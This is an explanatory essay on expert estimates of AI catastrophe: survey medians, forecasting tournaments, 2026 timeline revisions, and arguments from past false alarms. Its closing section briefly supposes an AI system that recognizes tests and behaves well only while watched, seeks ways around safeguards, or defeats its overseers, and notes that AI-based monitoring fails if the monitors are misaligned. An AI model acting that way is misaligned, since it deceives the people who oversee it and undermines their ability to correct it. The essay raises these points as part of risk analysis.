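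A respected result can lead other scientists away from the right answer. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, the g-factor. They expected 1 and got 1.02, though the true value is about 2. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

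The usual figure of 5 Tg of soot from an India–Pakistan war may be a similar anchor. Simulations have started from it since 2007, with good reason, because a shared starting point makes their results comparable. But nobody has measured it, and repeated use can lead people to mistake the assumption for a finding.

Over longer periods physicists do correct themselves. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) shows that recommended values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, have converged since 1941, although several times the new value lay outside the old margin of error. Experts seem to underestimate their errors more when they forecast human behavior than when they make measurements. If errors followed the bell curve, outcomes would fall more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate about 5% of the time. In the model that Hammitt and Shlyakhter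 use to describe past errors, outcomes fall that far away about 25% of the time for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because, unlike experts on worldwide catastrophe, they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results.

Scientists also tend to respond too little to strong evidence. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports a survey of 1,096 psychologists, who rated their confidence in published findings before and after teams of laboratories repeated the studies. When the new results were discouraging, average confidence fell from 63% to 28%, while a Bayesian calculation from the psychologists' starting beliefs gave 5%. When the results were encouraging, confidence rose from 68% to 80%,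 against a calculated 97%. Confidence therefore moved about 60% as far as the calculation implied after discouraging results, and about 40% as far after encouraging ones.

The calculation assumes complete trust in the repeated studies, so some caution was reasonable. But even psychologists who gave those studies the highest possible ratings changed their beliefs too little. Those with a personal investment in a finding were no slower to give it up, which is some evidence that self-interest doesn't explain every expert's stubbornness.

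People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which 500 people started with even odds between two possibilities and received one clue of known reliability. By the formula that best fitted their answers, a clue that should have raised their confidence from 50% to 51% raised it to about 52%, and one that should have raised it to 90% raised it only to about 83%. People switched from overreacting to underreacting when a clue was right about 64% of the time. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern, moving too much long before the outcome and too little near the end.

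If experts on catastrophe behave like this, they will give too much weight to headlines, a colleague's confidence or another uneventful year, and too little to a decisive measurement. NASA's scientists may have given too little weight to their own satellite readings over Antarctica, to which they responded slowly.

Professional experience does not reliably correct overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted untrue claims. Such an error could produce a false alarm or a false assurance, depending on the claim.

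Debate may not bring forecasters' views much closer together either. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters had incentives to persuade one another about the dangers facing humanity over the next century. Their views had barely converged after months of discussion and millions of words.

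## How estimates of AI catastrophe have moved

AI researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance of catastrophe thousands of times, often calling it *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", whereas experts on the earlier dangers seldom put a number on it. Between 2016 and 2023, the typical AI researcher's estimate stayed at about 5%, even as researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Since then, forecasters have again moved up the dates by which they expect powerful AI, and some well-known researchers have sounded more alarmed. It is unclear whether AI researchers in general have become more alarmed, because the latest published results from the main survey of them are from 2023.

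### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, leads the main survey, which she and her colleagues first ran in 2016. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the survey population as 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference the year before. Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. In 2023 they invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two.

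Respondents in every wave were asked to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2022 and 2023 surveys also included questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one randomly chosen version of these questions.

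The table gives median answers, with means in brackets. They come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and its 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, which 524 of 2,652 invited researchers answered.

| Outcome | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
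| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 2% | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | – | – | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | – | – | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | – | – | 5% (14.4%) |

The median estimate was 5% in three surveys over seven years, the same figure that participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave for extinction by superintelligent AI. But because people favor round numbers, many answers can change without moving the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The mean answer to the direct question about extinction rose slightly, which doesn't support a general fall in concern.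 Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, but a true drop of five points would probably still have been visible.

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and a common objection is that worried people are more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of people who answered the first question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a motivated minority cannot have produced the overall median. Selection may also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field's potential.

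Grace's evidence against bias also raises doubts about how much thought went into the answers. If people who have barely considered a question give the same median as everyone else, many of them may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't dismiss it". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In Grace's surveys, people who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher numbers, although they may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried.

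### Newer evidence, from 2024 to 2026

Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024 and said in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". The 2023 answers are still the usual point of comparison, though they predate most of the AI systems now in use.

A November 2026 survey suggests that researchers have grown more wary of advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, and people can want a slowdown for reasons other than catastrophe, so the comparison is only suggestive.

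Another recent figure is easy to misread as an update. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered an adapted version of Grace's extinction question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap from Grace's results to the audience, which chose to attend. The organizers had also added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded" and asked people to choose a range instead of writing a number.

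The second figure comes from AI systems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments, since the models have probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating the models' agreement as confirmation of the human estimates is therefore likely to count some of the same opinions twice.

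### Why the figures are hard to compare

Different estimates cover different outcomes. Extinction is narrower than "existential catastrophe", which usually also includes cases where people survive but permanently lose control. Many public figures use even looser terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Either description could fit a disaster that most people survive.

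The estimates also cover different periods. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The first estimate is about 26 times the second, but it covers ten years rather than 78. If each risk were spread evenly over its period, the first would be about 200 times higher per year.

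Means and medians can give different impressions of the same group. If ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74 percent, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in Grace's 2023 survey. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is better for someone who wants to weight every respondent's view equally, but a few very high estimates can pull it up.

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on how the question is worded. Those asked how likely people are to lose control of AI and go extinct as a result gave a median of 10%, while those asked how likely AI advances are to cause extinction in any way gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second question includes the outcome in the first and so cannot have a lower probability. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to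 be due to chance. Naming a mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

Other groups are even more sensitive to how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so their answers might not shift as much. Still, a change of a few percentage points between two surveys means little unless the wording stayed the same.

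### Attempts to reach agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested whether argument could narrow these differences. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which views barely converged (see the previous section), brought together experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or existential risk in general, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

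The tournament ran from June to October. Over four stages, participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for persuasion, which gave participants a reason to explain their thinking to people who disagreed with them. Survey respondents seldom have such a reason.

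Their median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them, were as follows.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

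The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts' interval was so wide that it overlapped with the superforecasters'. Superforecasters disagreed most clearly with people who study existential risk in general.

The institute next tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes two groups. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

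Neither group moved much toward the other. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point. Even if every further crux closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take 14 of them to halve the disagreement.

The idea of an expected narrowing may seem to clash with the rule that people should not expect their own estimates to move on average. It does not, because the two sides can disagree about how likely the crux event is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned group gives some event a 60% chance and would move to 22% if it happened and 17% if it didn't. By their own lights the average is

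0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 17% = 20%,

so they expect no net change. The skeptics give the event a 20% chance and would hardly move either way. An onlooker who splits the difference and puts the event at 40% would expect the concerned group to end up at

0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 17% = 19%,

which is a narrowing of one point.

The size of the gap also explains why a few years of news might not close it. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Few events before 2030 would provide evidence that strong without being disasters themselves. The two groups agreed more about a broader set of harms from AI, so part of their dispute was specific to existential catastrophe in this century.

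### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Four concerned AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
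| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. This counts in favor of the experts, who also gave higher estimates of catastrophe. But it amounts to little more than one test, because most results in the table have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected.

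The experts' advantage also disappeared in climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million metric tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

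Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such rules.

The institute then checked whether people who forecast more accurately in the short term gave higher or lower estimates of long-term catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their record, or the experts' high estimates because they foresaw AI progress. It does not show that short-term accuracy is unrelated to skill at judging long-term risk. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and someone can predict AI test scores well without knowing whether a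 very capable system would follow its developers' instructions. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Timelines and catastrophe estimates

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive is a *timeline*, and a shorter timeline is not the same as a higher chance of catastrophe. If powerful AI is the only route to the catastrophe, and any disaster follows soon after its arrival, then

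chance of catastrophe by a date = chance that powerful AI arrives by that date × chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2030, a 95% chance that it arrives by 2100, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does arrive. Then progress speeds up, and she raises her arrival estimates to 80% by 2030 and 97% by 2100.

| Chance of catastrophe | Before | After, if the danger from powerful AI is the same (20%) | After, if haste makes it more dangerous (30%) |
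|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| By 2100 | 19% | 19% | 29% |

If the forecaster thinks the technology is as dangerous as before, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 doubles, but her estimate for 2100 hardly changes. The 2100 estimate rises much only if she also thinks people will have too little time to make the technology safe.

In Grace's surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, but the median estimates of the chance of extinction did not change. Even the dates depend on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116.

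The newest large panel has replaced these timelines but not the extinction estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the survey wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

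The experts' date is three years later than the one Grace's respondents gave in 2023, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. This may be partly because Grace asked when such machines would be *feasible*, while the panel's question requires a commercial product and a majority who recognize it. The comparison is not evidence that experts have lengthened their timelines.

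A question the panel answered twice, nine months apart, is better evidence of change. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Months of debate in 2022 had done little to reduce their disagreement about extinction, so on some questions events may change people's minds more than arguments do. But a technology can rank high on this scale by doing good or harm, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

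The sharpest recent change in timelines came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, which moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier.

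The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

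Lifland and his colleagues named one main piece of evidence for revising their forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. An observation that surprising is a good reason to revise a forecast, though METR thought the overall speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

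Three revisions in the same direction might also mean that the group had been too slow to respond to earlier evidence. Three are too few to tell, since they would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this criticism of forecasters more generally, arguing that many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about their own progress.

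The November update's main forecasts are about dates and abilities, not the probability of catastrophe, so they do not show how far the group's estimates of catastrophe moved. The group's members clearly think the faster schedule is more dangerous, but they did not put a number on the danger. They wrote that companies were not on track to make such a system safe, that using an unsafe one to build its successors would leave people in "an extremely bad position", and that the industry should pause. That reasoning belongs in the last column of the table above.

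### Individual researchers

Individuals' public estimates also mix different dates and dangers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a 50% estimate for both Paul Christiano, who helped create the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. It took the figures from a Wikipedia list of estimates of the chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction. Lists like this often combine answers to different questions.

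Christiano's statements in 2026 were about how soon the danger might come. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November, Mowshowitz reports, he thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until developers were much better at security and at making AI systems do what people intend. Someone who already put the total risk near 50% could say all this without raising that estimate, because they would be expecting the same danger sooner.

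Others have given estimates with no earlier figure for comparison. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His figure is twice the median in Grace's 2023 survey, but almost half of the researchers surveyed had also said at least 10%, so his estimate does not show that opinion has shifted.

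Mowshowitz read the November evidence more cautiously than the AI Futures Project did. He agreed that timelines should be shorter, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He considered it realistic, "although unlikely", that humanity would lose control of its future that year.

It is hard to find prominent researchers who have publicly lowered a numerical estimate of AI catastrophe. The clearest recorded fall is in a group average, which dropped from 14% to 9% on Grace's question about "extremely bad" outcomes. This scarcity may reflect what gets attention as much as what researchers believe. Scientists have a reason to give interviews when they become more frightened, but little reason to announce that their estimate has fallen from 5% to 2%. Skeptics also have hardly any room to lower their estimates, since someone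 who starts at 0.12% could halve that figure without anyone noticing.

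## What the record implies for estimates of AI catastrophe

Many people argue that current estimates of AI catastrophe are probably too high, because experts have repeatedly warned that a new technology might destroy civilization and civilization is still here. This argument needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to be informative about it. Most of the dispute is about which cases belong in the set and how they turned out.

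### The case for cutting the estimates

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, made the argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He starts with the years after the First World War, when politicians and novelists widely expected the next war to end civilization. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, spoke of aircraft wiping out European civilization. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. Within about a decade, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before the war. Later generations feared fallout that would cover the Earth, nuclear winter, mass starvation in the 1970s, metals running out and a planet too hot to live on.

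In Landau-Taylor's account, these fears all developed in much the same way. Thinkers describe a process that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then write vivid scenarios in which it happens within a decade or two, based on much weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original idea. He thinks the weak step is going from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that AI forecasters take it when they feed guesses into elaborate models.

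This is stronger than a list of failed prophecies, because it explains why alarms would keep appearing even if nothing were wrong. An alarm is informative only if experts raise alarms more often about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 new technologies could really cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that experts sound the alarm about all of those and about a fifth of the harmless ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

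0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

If experts raise alarms about half of the harmless technologies, the chance falls to 2%. So someone who takes an alarm seriously because respected people raised it should ask how often respected people have raised other alarms. Landau-Taylor does not say how much to discount predictions of AI catastrophe, and he still wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

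In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green (2011) tried to make this kind of reasoning systematic. He used structured analogies, a method in which researchers collect situations that resemble a current one, discard those that fail fixed criteria, and forecast from how the rest turned out. Green gathered 71 suggestions from experts and published work. He kept 26 alarms in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast that people's effects on the environment would cause a human catastrophe, and campaigners had called for strong action. By his count, none of the forecasts was accurate, and governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20.

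Green predicted that global warming would prove to be another false alarm. His manuscript is unpublished, and the world has kept warming since he wrote it, which counts against his method. But anyone could apply the same method to AI, and 26 false alarms in 26 cases would be hard to ignore if the sample were fair.

The optimizer's curse is a separate, statistical reason to lower the estimates, and *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies it to lists of threats to humanity. The threat at the top of a list ranked by estimated probability tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten threats each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The highest estimate will then almost certainly be 10%. AI is often at the top of such lists, so there is reason to suspect that its estimate is too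 high. But the size of the correction depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows, and the problem is less serious for a survey that asks only about AI.

### Replies to the argument

People who compile lists of false alarms usually want to prove a point. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had cited as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this standard: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Critics had written, for example, that acid rain posed little or no threat to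 American forests, but a federal research program later found damage in sensitive mountain forests.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of this study used questionable criteria and labeled many highly uncertain risks "real". The acid rain case partly supports him, since damage to some mountain forests is much less than what people originally feared. The definition also leaves out alarms that no government acted on, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, which most people would call a false alarm. So neither 4 out of 88 nor Green's 26 out of 26 is the rate at which fears prove false. The two counts differ mainly because Green looked for alarms, while Hansen and Tickner looked for mistakes in other people's lists of alarms.

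Some dangers failed to materialize because people acted on the warnings. Landau-Taylor himself includes chlorofluorocarbons among the problems that industrial society solved, and says that most wealthy countries mandated the cleanup of pollution. They did so partly because scientists had warned them. A history of averted disasters is reassuring only about the chance of disaster when people respond to warnings, which differs from the chance if they ignore them. Anyone who lowers their estimate for AI because people acted on past warnings, and then ignores the present one, removes their reason for lowering it. This argument does not apply to dangers that were never possible, such as the ignition of the atmosphere.

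Other dangers proved real or remain untested. A reader who dismissed the ozone warnings in 1984, after two downward revisions, would have been proved wrong within a year. Landau-Taylor counts nuclear winter among the failed prophecies, but no country has fought the war that would test it. Observation selection also makes every past fear of human extinction look like a false alarm, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

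A more sweeping reply is that the past is no guide at all. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects arguments from earlier technologies because technological change is now unprecedented and accelerating. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedents or close analogies for AI catastrophe and declines to make a prediction. But if earlier false alarms are irrelevant because AI is new, then so are earlier disasters, and the record gives people no reason to raise or lower their estimates.

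### What five harmless outcomes can show

Even a reader who grants that the old cases are relevant has very few of them. Five famous fears have so far passed without a catastrophe: atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA, nuclear winter, grey goo and collider black holes. Suppose that each had really deserved a probability of 10%, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance that all five would pass harmlessly is

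0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%.

The last column of the table includes only the three most firmly settled cases. It leaves out nuclear winter and grey goo because the events that would trigger them have not happened.

| Probability each fear deserved | Chance that all five pass harmlessly | Chance that all three pass harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 97% |
| 10% | 59% | 73% |
| 50% | 3% | 12.5% |

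If such fears deserved a 50% probability, there would have been only a 3% chance of a record like this one, or 12.5% on the stricter count. At 10%, the record would be unsurprising. It is therefore evidence against very high starting estimates, but it is little help in distinguishing 10% from 1%, the range that many AI researchers and forecasters argue about.

Five harmless outcomes are weak evidence that the true rate is low. Someone who initially thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% has an average estimate of 5.5%. The five outcomes should raise her confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 62% and reduce her average estimate to 4.4%. She would need about 31 harmless outcomes in a row to become 95% sure of the lower rate. Green's 26 would come close, so it matters a lot whether his list is a fair sample.

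A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a short record directly into a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of catastrophe in the next case at 1 in 7, or about 14%, after five cases without one, and at 1 in 5 after three. Both figures are higher than the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5%, so the history that is supposed to justify lowering the estimate can also be used to raise it. But most of the 1 in 7 comes from the rule's starting assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which gives a 50% chance before any cases are counted.

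In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used a different starting assumption that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. This changes the formula to (*s* + ½) ÷ (*n* + 1), which gives about 8% for five cases and 12.5% for three. He counted inventions that had once seemed threatening and estimated a 0.61% to 6.33% chance that the next one would cause extinction. By this formula, about 81 harmless inventions would produce the low figure and about seven the high one. The tenfold range therefore depends on whether someone counts, say, each new weapon separately or all weapons as one category. He acknowledges that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective and that the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption.

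Adding a single case can also change the answer a great deal. If ozone depletion counts as a sixth case, and as a fear that came true, Laplace's rule gives 2 in 8, or 25%. This estimate is no better, because ozone depletion is also a famous case, and governments prevented the worst of it.

The arithmetic also assumes that the outcomes were independent, and they probably were not. If the living world is generally hard for newcomers to overrun, for example, that would help make both altered bacteria and self-copying machines harmless. In the extreme case where a single hidden fact decided all five outcomes, they would count as one observation of no catastrophe. That observation has a 90% chance if the catastrophe rate is 10% and a 50% chance if the rate is 50%, so it would not be surprising even at the higher rate. Observation selection also reduces the count, because of the three settled fears,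 only a laboratory epidemic would probably have left people to record it. A reader who fully accepts this argument has only one firmly settled case left, recombinant DNA.

A common rate for all five is artificial. Bethe thought there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere, for reasons that applied only to nitrogen. He was right, but that should reassure us about AI only if AI has the features that let physicists and biologists settle the earlier questions.

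### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Well-tested physics ruled out atmospheric ignition by showing that hot air loses energy faster than it can produce it. Physics also limits AI, because computers need chips and electricity, signals take time to travel, and even a brilliant machine would have to wait for physical experiments to finish. Freitas argued similarly that waste heat would slow self-copying machines. But these limits look far too loose to guarantee safety. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence in a small, low-power object, and nobody has derived a limit just above that level. The known limits give more reason to doubt that AI could take over overnight than to doubt that it could take over at all.

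Cosmic rays had already produced collisions like the colliders' many times, which was reassuring. The nearest natural equivalent for AI is the arrival of a much more intelligent species, and it is not reassuring. After humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Freitas-Groff collected estimates of the share of species that go extinct because a newly capable one appears. They ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried experts started from the comparison with a more intelligent species, while the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

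One weakness of the comparison is that humans evolved to compete for food and land, whereas people build AI systems, choose their training and can switch them off. Most species also survived the arrival of humans. Governments and corporations may be a better comparison, since they can do things no individual can and control a large share of the world's resources, yet have not wiped out the people outside them. But they consist of people and need them, which might not be true of a very capable AI. Known extinction threats such as asteroids and supernovas are another possible class. Freitas-Groff's weighted average for them is about 0.005% over fifty years, less than a thousandth of the average for species. His estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and on how he combines the figures.

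Biologists learned a good deal about recombinant DNA from small tests, because a mouse that resisted infection in a cage would probably resist it elsewhere. AI researchers have some advantages over those biologists, since they can run the same system thousands of times, record everything it does and examine its internal workings. They can also use each generation of systems to check predictions based on the previous one. But the dangerous case is a system capable of defeating its overseers, and tests on less capable systems may not show how it would behave. Castle Bravo illustrates the risk of such extrapolation. Its designers had an earlier hydrogen bomb test to go on and still underestimated the yield by a factor of about 2.5.

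Nitrogen does not respond to a safety calculation. Bacteria evolve, but they don't know that someone has a plan to contain them. An AI system might recognize a test and behave well until it was over, or look for ways around a safeguard, which is why Freitas-Groff expects a hazard with goals of its own to do more damage than an accident. Adaptation also undermines estimates that treat safeguards as separate. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a model in which disaster requires four barriers to fail. If each has a 50% chance of holding, the risk appears to be

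0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

But one barrier is *alignment*, giving AI systems the goals people intend, and another is *oversight*, catching and correcting systems that misbehave. Much oversight relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and it fails if the monitoring systems are misaligned too. Suppose half of the chance that oversight works depends on trustworthy AI. Its chance of working then drops from 50% to 25% if alignment fails, which raises the overall risk to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%.

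People also adapt. Companies fix faults, governments pass laws, and users stop trusting a product that has hurt someone. The skeptics and the worried experts in the adversarial collaboration disagreed partly about how well society would respond. That may depend on whether smaller disasters happen first, since people rarely redesign an industry before it has had an accident.

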